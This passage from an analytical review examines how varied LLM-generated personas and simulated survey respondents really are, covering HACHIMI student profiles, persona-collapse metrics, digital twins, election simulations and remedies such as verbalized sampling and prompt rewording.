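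Quotas remove this sort of skew from any attribute they cover. *DeepPersona* (2025) likewise draws age, gender, occupation and location from tables instead of letting the model choose, because models default to the majority culture and to optimism. HACHIMI's quotas worked as intended. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and actual shares was 0.0001 for grade and rounded to zero for gender and achievement. The published counts for the 48 combinations of grade and achievement range from 20,632 to 22,328, although they add up to 1,024,307, not a million.

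But a few quotas provide only a small part of the information needed to tell a million students apart. Telling them all apart takes about 20 bits, or 20 yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

| Quotas | Cells | Profiles per cell | Bits from quotas | Bits left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade, gender, achievement | 12 × 2 × 4 = 96 | about 10,400 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
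| The same, plus four subject groups | 384 | about 2,600 | 8.6 | 11.3 |

Within a cell, the prompts differ only in the seed, so the profiles are practically independent draws. Suppose that in every cell, 70% of the profiles are of one type and 10% are of each of three others, which gives an effective number of 2.6 types. If no type occurs in more than one cell, the 384 cells together have as much variety as about 1,000 equally common types with 1,000 profiles each. If the model repeats the same four types in every cell and changes only the labels, the effective number for the whole corpus is still 2.6. Quotas can therefore multiply the variety by anything from 1 to 384, and the number of profiles per cell is the same in both cases.

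More quotas would help up to a point. Twelve further attributes with two values each would create about 1.6 million cells, more than there are profiles. But the schedule would then need a target frequency for each cell, and no survey of students is large enough to estimate these frequencies.

The model fills in whatever the quotas leave open, and this can bring the skew back. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of each persona. A simulation of the 2024 US presidential election that used one type of model-written persona predicted a Democratic sweep. In HACHIMI, the scheduler supplies four attributes, and the model writes everything about personality, values, friends and mental health.

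### Right totals, wrong combinations

Quotas on single traits don't control how those traits are combined. If a school of 100 students must have 50 high achievers and 50 happy students, it can meet both quotas when all the high achievers are happy and everyone else is unhappy, or when happiness is unrelated to achievement, with 25 students in each combination.

HACHIMI directly controls the combinations of grade, gender and achievement, but not how achievement combines with the rest of the profile. Jiang and colleagues converted the level words in each paragraph to numbers, averaged them, and correlated the result with the four achievement levels. The correlation was 0.77 for values, 0.84 for mental health and 0.90 for creativity. They present this as a sign that the descriptions follow the intended design.

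Among real students the links are much weaker. Bücker, Nuraydin and colleagues (2018), in *Subjective well-being and academic achievement*, combined 47 studies with 38,946 participants and found a correlation of 0.164. They conclude that low achievers don't necessarily report low well-being, and high achievers don't necessarily report high well-being. *The mediating role of learning self-efficacy* reports stronger links of 0.34 for junior and 0.35 for senior high school students. For creativity, Beghetto and Karwowski (2018), in *Educational Consequences of Creativity*, cite a correlation of 0.22 when both measures are general. For task-specific measures, they cite 0.38 in mathematics and 0.31 in language.

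Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Achievement accounts for about 70% of the variation in the profiles' written mental health, but for 3% of the variation in real students' well-being, or 12% with the higher figure. Questionnaires contain random error that written levels don't, and this weakens the correlation for real students. But error can't explain most of the gap. If both real measures had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for the error would raise the correlation only from 0.164 to 0.23.

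The prompts account for much of the rest. They require each profile to have a minimum number of dimensions at a middle or low level, so that the model doesn't describe every student as excellent. The minimum depends on the student's achievement.

| Achievement level | Values (of 7) | Creativity (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| High | no set number | no set number |
| Medium | at least 1 | at least 2 |
| Low | at least 2 | at least 3 |
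| Poor | at least 3 | at least 4 |

If a model did the minimum, gave high achievers no low ratings, and rated everything else equally high, achievement would correlate at 1.0 with values and 0.98 with creativity. For the two lowest achievement levels, the prompts also forbid combining a good overall mental state, high happiness and low risk of both depression and anxiety. This excludes contented children who do badly at school, who are common in real classrooms.

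This makes the population less varied in a way that no measure of wording would reveal, because the more closely the other traits follow achievement, the less information they add to the achievement label. The rules were a sensible response to the model's habit of praising everyone, but they replaced one kind of uniformity with another. Requiring some weaknesses in every profile, whatever the achievement level, would have countered the praise without linking the other traits to achievement.

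Other projects specify the combinations themselves. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a graph whose arrows show which traits depend on others. A program draws each trait after the ones it depends on, so it might choose an age first, then an occupation from the probabilities for that age. Separate rules exclude impossible combinations but keep unusual ones. *MetaPersona* (2026) selects traits relevant to the task and assigns their values from demographic attributes, using relationships found in published social science. A builder of student profiles could use the correlation of 0.164 in this way to draw a well-being level for each slot before the model writes anything. The accuracy of such a population depends on the studies used, and the model still has to guess any relationship that nobody has measured.

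### Equal tiers and real schools

HACHIMI gives each achievement level a quarter of the corpus, but the levels are not quarters of a school.

| Label | School ranking | Real share | Share of corpus | Weight to restore real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | top 10% | 10% | 25% | 0.4 |
| Medium | 10–30% | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Low | 30–50% | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Poor | bottom 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |

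Three quarters of the profiles therefore describe students in the upper half of their school. The bottom half has half its real share of profiles and the top tenth has two and a half times its share, although Jiang and colleagues write that the equal tiers oversample struggling learners. Students labeled "low" rank above half their school, yet the prompts require their profiles to show signs of weaker mental health or some risk of distress.

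Equal tiers suit tests of a tutoring system, because the developer wants enough students at every level, and the researchers describe the corpus as a benchmark. But the unweighted corpus gives wrong estimates for a school. Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% of students in the four tiers dread mathematics. The plain average over the corpus is 30%, but the figure for the school is 41%.

Because each profile records its tier, weights can correct this. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, so a million weighted profiles are about as informative as 735,000 unweighted ones. The link between achievement and mental health is harder to correct. Weighting could make contented low achievers count for more only if the corpus contains some, and the prompts were designed to exclude them.

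### Agreement with real student surveys

Jiang and colleagues also tested the profiles against surveys of real students. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered questions from the China Education Panel Survey (CEPS) as each student. Using the survey's Grade 8 data, they divided real and simulated students into 16 groups by achievement, gender and psychological risk, with 200 profiles in each. For each topic, they correlated the real students' 16 group averages with the simulated students' averages. The values in the HACHIMI column below are the baseline's correlations plus the reported gains.

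| Topic | Single-pass | HACHIMI |
|---|---|---|
| Educational aspirations | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Attention from teachers | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of mathematics | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Relationship with mother | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Seeking help when in trouble | −0.40 | 0.24 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Own health | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Strictness of parents | −0.27 | −0.50 |

HACHIMI did better on 16 of the 17 topics. Each correlation rests on only 16 points and the paper reports no repeated runs, so a single gain of 0.1 means little, but so many gains in one direction are harder to dismiss. The topics are not independent, though, because achievement affects the answers to many of the questions. A simulated student described as near the top of the class will probably say that mathematics is easy and that they plan to go to university.

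Results were similar for PISA 2022, an international study of students, in five world regions. Correlations for finding mathematics easier than other subjects rose by 0.27 to 0.29, and correlations for confidence in mathematics reached at least 0.95 in every region. Correlations for housework and family care were between −0.59 and −0.77, worse than the baseline in every region.

The results on distress are weaker than they look, because the researchers used distress to form the groups. In the PISA test, a real student counted as high-risk if their score on an index of psychosomatic symptoms was in the top quarter for the region, so the real averages on that index must differ sharply between high-risk and low-risk groups. Simulated students who answered according to the risk in their profiles would easily reproduce this difference. Yet the correlation for this index was between 0.09 and 0.13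 in all five regions, about the same as for the single-pass profiles.

One possible reason is that achievement and mental health are closely linked in the profiles. If low achievers report symptoms whatever their assigned risk, the simulated averages will follow achievement while the real ones follow risk. The assigned risk levels could also be wrong, since a program uses fixed rules to infer them from each profile's text. Breaking down the simulated answers by achievement and by risk would separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't do this.

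Even perfect agreement would not show whether the profiles are varied, because a correlation between group averages does not measure how much the students within a group differ. If all 200 profiles in a group were copies of one student whose answers matched the group's average, the correlation would not change.

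## Whether different profiles behave like different people

Even a varied set of student profiles doesn't guarantee varied answers, because a simulation depends on how a model answers when it plays them.

### How different profiles lead to the same answer

A model playing a profile receives the profile and a question in one prompt. Apart from random variation from sampling, two profiles get different answers only if some difference between them changes the probabilities of the possible answers. If only grade and achievement level had any effect, a million different student profiles would behave like 48 students. Xiao and colleagues give an example of this persona collapse from Qwen3-32B. Two personas that differed in many attributes both chose the neutral answer to a sensitive moral question, as did most of the model's most liberal and most conservative personas.

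Long profiles don't prevent homogeneity. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested digital twins, which are simulations of particular real people. GPT-4.1 received each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters, and answered new questions in that person's place. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the real person's, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no profile and 0.132 away from its answer with 14 demographic facts. Most of the 500 answers therefore added little to the effect of the demographics.

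### Coverage, clustering and dimension

Xiao and colleagues measured collapse in a whole population with a personality test in which respondents rate 44 statements from 1 to 5. Each respondent's ratings form a point with 44 coordinates, and a population forms a cloud of points. They used three measures to compare the simulated clouds with the cloud for 2,058 Americans who had taken the same test.

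Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. For each real person j, let r_j be the distance to the k-th nearest other real person, and let s_j be the distance to the nearest persona. Then

coverage = (number of people with s_j ≤ r_j) / (number of people)

A neighbourhood counts as covered whether it contains one persona or a thousand, so coverage doesn't show whether most of a population is concentrated in one place. A population that lacks depth can also score high. In an illustration by Xiao and colleagues, points along a single curved line fall in enough human neighbourhoods to score 0.89.

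The Hopkins statistic measures clustering using two sums of distances. S₁ is the sum of the distances from randomly chosen points in the region the personas occupy to the persona nearest each point. S₂ is the sum of the distances from an equal number of personas to their nearest neighbours.

Hopkins statistic = S₁ / (S₁ + S₂)

If the points are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and the statistic is near 0.5. In a clustered population, the personas are close to each other but far from most random places. If those distances average 1 and 3, for example, the statistic is 0.75. It falls below 0.5 when the points are evenly spaced, as on a grid. The formula uses no data from real people, so moving all the personas far away from the human population would not change the result.

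Local intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways there are to vary around a given point. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours, but on a plane it quadruples it. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all the neighbours are therefore close to the outer edge. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

dimension = −1 / [average of ln(r_i / r_k) for i from 1 to k − 1]

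With five neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the estimated dimension is 1.2, close to that of a line. With distances of 0.90, 0.93, 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00, it is about 17. The estimate also doesn't take into account where the human responses lie, and random answers raise it, so a respondent who rolled a die for every statement would increase the dimension without resembling anyone.

### What eight models did with 1,144 personas

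The researchers sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, hobbies, criminal record and five personality traits, each set to low, neutral or high. They removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant, and kept unusual but possible ones. Eight models then played the remaining 1,144 personas. Four were general assistants, and four had extra training in role-play (CoSER-Llama, CoSER-Qwen, HER and MiniMax-M2-Her).

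| Respondents | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| HER 32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Human coverage is 1.00 because the human sample was compared with itself. A second sample of 1,144 people would cover about 89% of the neighbourhoods if k were 5, and 73% if k were 3, so Qwen3 4B's coverage of 0.80 may be close to the human level. The model's dimension, however, is only half the human figure.

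For seven of the models, the answers have a dimension between 4.6 and 7.3. The test measures the same five traits that the profiles specify, so a model that chose every answer from those trait levels alone would produce answers with about five dimensions. These models probably did something close to this. People with the same level of a trait still answer individual statements differently, which adds dimensions. The profiles also help to explain the clustering, because five traits with three levels each give only 243 combinations for 1,144 personas.

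MiniMax-M2-Her scored best on clustering and had the highest dimension, but its personas were near only 6% of the real people. It used the five answer options almost equally often, and its personas' scores only weakly followed their assigned traits. Partly random answers would produce all of these results. Without a human reference, this population would have looked like the most diverse of the eight.

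Xiao and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 1,100 personas to see whether a larger population would help. As the samples grew, coverage and dimension rose slowly and stayed far below the human values, while clustering increased.

The other two tasks had no human reference, but they show a model can collapse on one task and not on another. CoSER-Llama gave the neutral answer 84% of the time on the personality test, but used the widest range of answers of any model on 131 moral scenarios. Qwen3 4B did the reverse, and all its personas gave the same answer on 17 of the scenarios.

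For the third task, each persona wrote three self-introductions. Llama 3.1 8B filled eleven slots in a fixed order, from a greeting through family, work and hobbies to a closing statement of identity. On average, the models' introductions mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and its country 86%, but its age only 30% and its social class 23%. The researchers counted keywords, so they could have missed indirect hints. MiniMax-M2-Her had the most complex introductions, but only 17% of the variation in their language came from differences between personas, and the rest came from differences between texts by the same persona. A varied set of texts can therefore come from a model that hardly distinguishes one persona from another.

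### When personas follow their traits too closely

Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation between a persona's assigned trait level and its score on that trait. Fidelity exceeded 0.9 in five models, and in those models the high and low personas scored 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations apart. A standard deviation here is the typical spread within each group, and psychologists usually call a gap of 2 huge. The researchers explain that a model can most easily keep the high personas above the low ones by pushing the two groups to opposite ends of the scale.

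A gap of 2 is too strict a standard for these groups, because it comes from comparisons such as men with women, while these groups are defined by the trait itself. If real people's levels of a trait followed a bell curve and a test measured them perfectly, the top and bottom thirds would be 4.1 standard deviations apart. The five models still exaggerate the gap, but by a factor of about two to three. Qwen3 4B and CoSER-Llama, with fidelities of about 0.8, had gaps of 4.2 and 4.1.

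The trade-off between fidelity and diversity also did not extend to coverage. High fidelity was associated with exaggerated gaps, but not with low coverage. MiniMax-M2-Her had both the lowest fidelity (0.41) and the lowest coverage.

Training models to play characters made the populations narrower. Coverage was 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.16 for its role-play version, CoSER-Llama. In the Qwen family, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after fine-tuning on characters and to 0.38 after reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning raised the dimension from 4.6 to 6.8. CoSER-Qwen is the researchers' own approximation of the intermediate stage, so how much each step contributed is less certain than the overall fall. Switching off reasoning in Qwen3 32B left its coverage unchanged.

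Seven of the eight models are open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none of the eight is a leading general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The personas were a stress test that deliberately included unusual people from several countries, while all the human respondents were American. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide reference would be harder to cover and would make the models look worse. They are probably right about coverage, but a mismatch between personas and respondents can also lower the score of a model that plays every persona well.

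### Comparisons with survey respondents

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) avoided much of this mismatch by comparing real and simulated people with the same demographic attributes. It used 100 questions each from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. A model answered them one at a time, with up to three of the same respondent's earlier answers in the prompt.

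The measure starts with the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one, averaged over the questions. It divides the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A result of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another human sample would be. Unlike coverage, the result keeps rising as the simulated people move further away.

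| Simulated by | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A separate human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with links between pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent random draws for each answer | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The independent draws reproduce the share of each answer but combine the answers at random, so a simulated person might hold a combination of views that no real person holds. The language models did worse than the independent draws. The comparison favours the two statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same human answers used for the evaluation. When they used those answers to correct the language models' answer shares, the language models beat the independent draws but not the statistical model with links.

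Some models stayed close to typical respondents and did not cover unusual ones. On the election survey, others produced people unlike any real respondent, as MiniMax-M2-Her did on the personality test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are larger than the models in the main comparison, were at best slightly better than independent draws and stayed closer to typical respondents than the smaller models did. Increasing the number of simulated people per group from 100 to 10,000 reduced the ratio to between 1.09 and 1.13 for three open models. If the trend continued, reaching 1 would take at least 500,000 simulated people per group.

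Simulated answers also varied too little in other comparisons. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that the standard deviation of simulated answers to the World Values Survey was only about 24% of that of real answers. Answers can also be too easy to predict from one another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were more strongly correlated than real philosophers' views. A population whose answers depended on only a few traits would have the same problem.

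More favourable results mostly measure accuracy, which can be high even when the simulated people are nearly alike. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites agents built from long interviews that reproduced people's survey answers 86% as consistently as the people themselves did when asked again. In the twin study by Peng and colleagues, random answers had an accuracy of 63%, the model's answers without a profile 73%, and its answers with the full profile 75%. The correlation between twins and their human counterparts was only about 0.20, compared with 0.15 when the model knew only the demographics, so the profiles carry some information about who differs from whom, but not much. Changing the temperature or using newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, raised the correlation to 0.23 at most.

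Wang and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. In one, changing the wording of a problem had an effect of 0.94 standard deviations on the twins and 0.76 on people, so the average effect appeared to replicate. But the correlation between a person's departure from the average and their twin's was 0.003, and the median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

### More detailed personas, more uniform votes

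A model that writes the profiles can add its own bias before any simulation starts. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* tested this with about a million personas of four kinds, with 1,000 of each kind per state. The simplest contained only age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without a model. A second kind added facts such as education, income and occupation, which a model chose from fixed lists. A third added personality, leisure and political views. The most detailed were free-form descriptions that a model wrote from the census facts.

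When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, the census personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 US presidential election. The vote shifted towards the Democrats as the model wrote more of each persona, and with the free descriptions they won every state, as mentioned earlier. Donald Trump actually carried 31 of the 50 states. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted towards the Democrats, even though the model's training text presumably included those results. The pattern also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another played them.

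Free descriptions are much richer than four census facts and far more varied in wording, but the simulated votes became more uniform. The descriptions were also more cheerful. They often used words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between 1,512 model-written personas and 126 people's descriptions of themselves. For Hispanic people, the average positivity score was 0.81 in the models' texts and 0.48 in the human ones.

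The shift also appeared outside elections. With more model-written detail, the personas increasingly preferred a $35,000 low-emission car to a $25,000 ordinary one, liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to compare with, so the shift could have brought some of the personas' answers closer to those of real people.

Building personas only from census facts does not remove all bias, because the model that plays them has its own. In a simulation of the 2020 election with census personas, most of the models leaned left, but Yi-34B leaned strongly right.

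### Why a thousand personas can be worth twenty people

Suppose a survey estimates a population's average answer, μ. Persona i answers μ + b + eᵢ, where b is an error that all the personas share and eᵢ is the persona's own deviation. The shared error varies by question and includes anything that shifts all the personas' answers in one direction, such as the model's political leaning or the cheerfulness of its profiles.

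Let σ² be the total variance of b + eᵢ over many questions, and let ρ be the share of it that comes from b. This makes ρ the correlation between the errors of any two personas. The personal deviations are independent, so averaging n of them divides their variance by n. But the average of n copies of b is still b. The variance of the survey's estimate around the true value is therefore

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

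If the errors of n profiles each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For m people with independent errors of the same variance, it is σ²/m. The n profiles therefore give an estimate as precise as one from n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent people.

| Personas | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 17 | 5 |
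| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

With a ρ of 0.05, a thousand personas are about as informative as 20 people, and so are a million, because the limit is 1/ρ. The earlier estimate that a million weighted student profiles are as informative as 735,000 unweighted ones holds only if there is no shared error.

A researcher can't find ρ from a single simulated survey. All the answers to a question contain the same b, which shifts their average without changing their spread, and the usual margin of error reflects only the spread. For a thousand digital twins, the standard error would be at most about 0.03 human standard deviations, since twins vary less than people. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average was actually off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from a sample of ten people.

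Personas can lack variety without sharing an error. If a thousand personas all gave exactly the population's average answer, their estimate of that average would be perfect, but they would be useless for studying differences between people. In practice, low variety and shared error often occur together, because answers that stay close to a model's default all share the default's error.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimated the limit for eight models. Using questions with known human answers, they looked for the largest number of simulated answers whose margin of error, widened by a fixed factor, still usually included the human average. After adjusting for that factor, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on 385 social and political opinion questions. On 412 school mathematics questions, every model was worth about 20 people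 or fewer. Their method differs from the formula above, but treating these numbers as 1/ρ gives a ρ of about 0.02 for opinions and 0.05 or more for mathematics.

Researchers can use a sample of real people to estimate the shared error and correct for it. The simulated answers then add precision only as far as they predict how individuals differ. Even a very large number of them can reduce the variance by at most the square of the correlation between people and their twins. In the experiments Wang and colleagues analysed, the highest correlation was 0.26, so adding twins would help as much as recruiting about 7% more participants. At the median correlation of 0.028, the gain is less than 0.1%.

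## Other ways to add variety: prompts, outside material, memory and retraining

Quotas fix a few attributes of each profile and duplicate filters discard the closest copies, but neither changes what a model tends to write in the rest of the profile. Other remedies try to change this by rewording the prompt, by drawing on lists the model writes, its earlier answers or outside material, or by retraining the model.

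### Rewording the prompt

The cheapest change is to ask differently. Schaeffer and colleagues compared a plain request for a metaphor about a topic with five alternatives, which they chose before seeing any results:

- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable one without clichés
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain
- a request addressed to a poet known for startling imagery
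- an instruction to work out what most language models would write and then do something else

The researchers sent each of the six prompts to 15 models 50 times for each of 12 topics, collecting 54,000 answers. One of their measures, effective rank, is e^H, where H is the entropy of the shares of variation along each independent direction in the embeddings. They also had a language model label the main idea of each answer where it could find one.

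| Measure | Plain prompt | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model | 17.4 | up to 28.9 |
| Effective rank with all models pooled | 43.7 | up to 120.2 |
| Share of the most common idea, among answers with a clear idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Answers with no clear idea | 20% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Each rewording produced more varied answers than the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics and embedding measures. The poet prompt was the most effective and produced the shortest answers, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

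The effect on ideas is much less clear. The most common idea's share fell somewhat, but the rise in the effective number of ideas was not statistically significant. The labelling model also found no clear idea in about two fifths of the answers to the strongest rewordings. Some of those answers may contain new ideas and others may be muddled, so the test does not show whether the variety of ideas really increased. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the rewordings harmed quality.

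Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, reached a similar result by counting answers that differ in substance. They trained a classifier to judge whether someone who had read one answer would benefit from seeing another. The classifier agreed with people on 79 of 100 test pairs. Telling three models to give every user a novel answer raised the count only slightly, as did paraphrasing the question each time.

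Another drawback of prompting against clichés is that, if the prompt works, a simulated school will have fewer typical students even if the model wasn't describing them too often.

Prompts are also part of a dispute about whether developers have to retrain their models. The Artificial Hivemind study argued for changes in training because min-p sampling had left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is no evidence about other methods, and that the study offered no evidence that a change in training would work. They doubt min-p because of an earlier paper by Schaeffer and others, which reanalysed two human evaluations by min-p's developers and found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. If min-p has no established effect, its failure doesn't show that repetition is hard to reduce.

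The study's argument can also be read more weakly, as saying that users shouldn't have to find the right words themselves. But a company can add such words to every prompt before the model receives it. The objection therefore defeats the min-p argument for retraining, but it doesn't show that prompts are enough. The rewording experiment doesn't show that either, because its effect on ideas is uncertain.

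### Asking for a list with probabilities

Verbalized sampling means asking a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. The published prompt requests five responses, sampled at random either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response must have a probability below 0.10. Zhang, Yu and colleagues derive the method from their account of typicality bias. By their reasoning, a model whose outputs are concentrated gives the most typical joke when asked for one joke, but the most typical distribution when asked for a distribution of jokes. They expect that distribution to resemble the one the model learned in pretraining.

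On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity of meaning as direct prompting, and human raters' scores rose by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of a base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, and lowering the probability limit increased variety.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested proportions by asking for the names of US states. Direct prompts repeatedly returned a few states, such as California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated, averaged over ten runs, were close to the frequencies of state names in a large collection of web text (Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12). This is good evidence that the model can still describe what it learned in pretraining. But a state's share of web text differs from its share of the population, so a survey would need another reference.

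The proportions also disappear if a builder keeps every answer on the list. Suppose a model lists a quiet student with probability 0.5, a sporty one with 0.3 and a rebellious one with 0.2. Keeping all three makes each type a third of the population. Drawing one profile according to these probabilities would preserve the proportions but discard the other two profiles.

Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request to generate all the answers. The table gives the coverage of possible answers when a model could give up to 100 answers.

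| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92% | 93% |
| The same request with probabilities | 94% | 87% |
| Original verbalized-sampling prompt | 89% | 78% |

These questions have a limited set of answers, so the result may not carry over to stories or personas. It still weakens the claim by Zhang, Yu and colleagues that stating the probabilities is the key to the improvement.

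Writing items in a list prevents repetition only within that list. If a builder needs a million profiles in lists of five, the model writes 200,000 lists, each without access to the others. In the exam-question test described earlier, the model wrote five questions at a time, and later lists still repeated earlier ones.

Habits of style can also survive verbalized sampling. *Synonymix* tried the method on its generated life stories, in which the same fluorescent lamp and kitchen floor kept turning up, and reports that even the low-probability stories consistently kept such details. This is an observation, with no counts given. It is consistent with a model choosing an unusual life but still describing it in its normal style.

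### Showing the model its earlier answers

A builder can instead keep one conversation going and ask each time for an answer unlike the previous ones. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, collecting eight answers per prompt. Each model's answers were about as varied as those of eight people. Neither paraphrasing nor the request for novelty had achieved this. GPT-4o and Gemini also scored higher than the people on a measure that combines novelty and quality.

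The people were eight of the paper's authors, all from one institution, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers. Eight answers are also far fewer than a population needs. The study did not measure how the method performs over long conversations, where its costs grow quickly.

If the model rereads every earlier profile before writing the next one, writing N profiles of L tokens each requires it to process about L·N(N − 1)/2 tokens of earlier profiles. With 500 tokens per profile, that is 14,000 tokens for eight profiles and about 250 million for a thousand. Storing intermediate results can reduce the computation needed for rereading, but the context window still limits how many profiles the model can read at once. A window of a million tokens holds at most 2,000 such profiles, or 0.2% of a corpus of one million profiles.

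The order of the answers also starts to matter, because the model is likely to give its most typical answers first and each later answer depends on the ones before it. The builder can't generate the profiles in parallel, and a bad profile early on affects all the later ones. In the translation study mentioned earlier, later answers in such a sequence even repeated earlier ones more often than independent draws repeated each other.

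More fundamentally, telling a model to write something new each time makes the proportions of the population wrong. The model will describe a common type of child only once or twice, so the method suits a stress test much better than a survey.

Dividing the work reduces these drawbacks. The model can write short sketches one after another, since a 20-token sketch is a twenty-fifth the length of a full profile, and then expand them in parallel. A program can also keep the record and count what the model has already used, so the prompt doesn't grow.

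### Starting from outside material

Outside material can add differences that a model would not have produced on its own. For Persona Hub, a collection of personas released in 2024, Ge and colleagues used the web. They gave a model web pages and had it describe someone likely to read, write or like each page, so a page about welding might lead to a welder. They then removed near-copies by comparing n-grams and embeddings. Paglieri and colleagues report that the collection contains one billion personas.

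The web is far more varied than repeated answers to one prompt, but it has its own imbalances that removing duplicates doesn't correct. Brief personas don't guarantee varied writing either. In the experiment with fine and coarse personas, adding detail made almost no difference to the wording of the answers.

#### Biographies for imaginary novelists

Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, took names from lists of real novelists and had GPT-5 write a biography of about 100 words for an imaginary author similar to each one in life and style. GPT-5 then wrote opening chapters from prompts that included a randomly chosen biography, asked for originality and told it to plan the chapter first. For comparison, it also wrote chapters from a one-sentence prompt that named only the genre. The table shows the average cosine similarity between texts of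 the same kind, so lower values mean more variety.

| Texts | Prize-nominated fiction | Science fiction | Mystery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human novels | 0.635 | 0.653 | 0.647 |
| Chapters with biographies | 0.580 | 0.601 | 0.610 |
| Chapters from the one-sentence prompt | 0.682 | 0.665 | 0.657 |

Wilkens did not test the parts of the longer prompt separately, but the biographies seem to have mattered most. Chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, higher than for the one-sentence prompt, even though their prompts also included all the other instructions. Those instructions therefore added little variety when the biography stayed the same. But a fixed biography also narrows the subject, so measuring the effect of the instructions alone would require a test without biographies.

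The generated chapters look more varied than the human novels, but the comparison is uneven. Each generated chapter has a single embedding, while the embedding of a human novel is an average over the whole book, which smooths out its peculiarities and makes novels look more alike.

The biographies also brought the chapters closer to human fiction. For the prize-nominated group, the average similarity to human novels rose from 0.525 to 0.541. This understates the change, because more varied texts have lower similarities to everything. Dividing each figure by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal similarities allows for this, and approximates the cosine between their average embeddings. The adjusted figure rises from about 0.80 to 0.89.

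Some habits remained. "Not" was the chapters' most distinctively overused word compared with the human novels, and the chapters often used words about writing, such as "sentence" and "paper". Telling the model to write as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016 had no measurable effect.

The list also limits how much variety the method can add. Wilkens had 233 biographies for the prize-style chapters. Generating a million profiles from 233 biographies would use each one about 4,300 times, and the figure of 0.71 indicates how alike the results could be.

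#### A program that spreads people out

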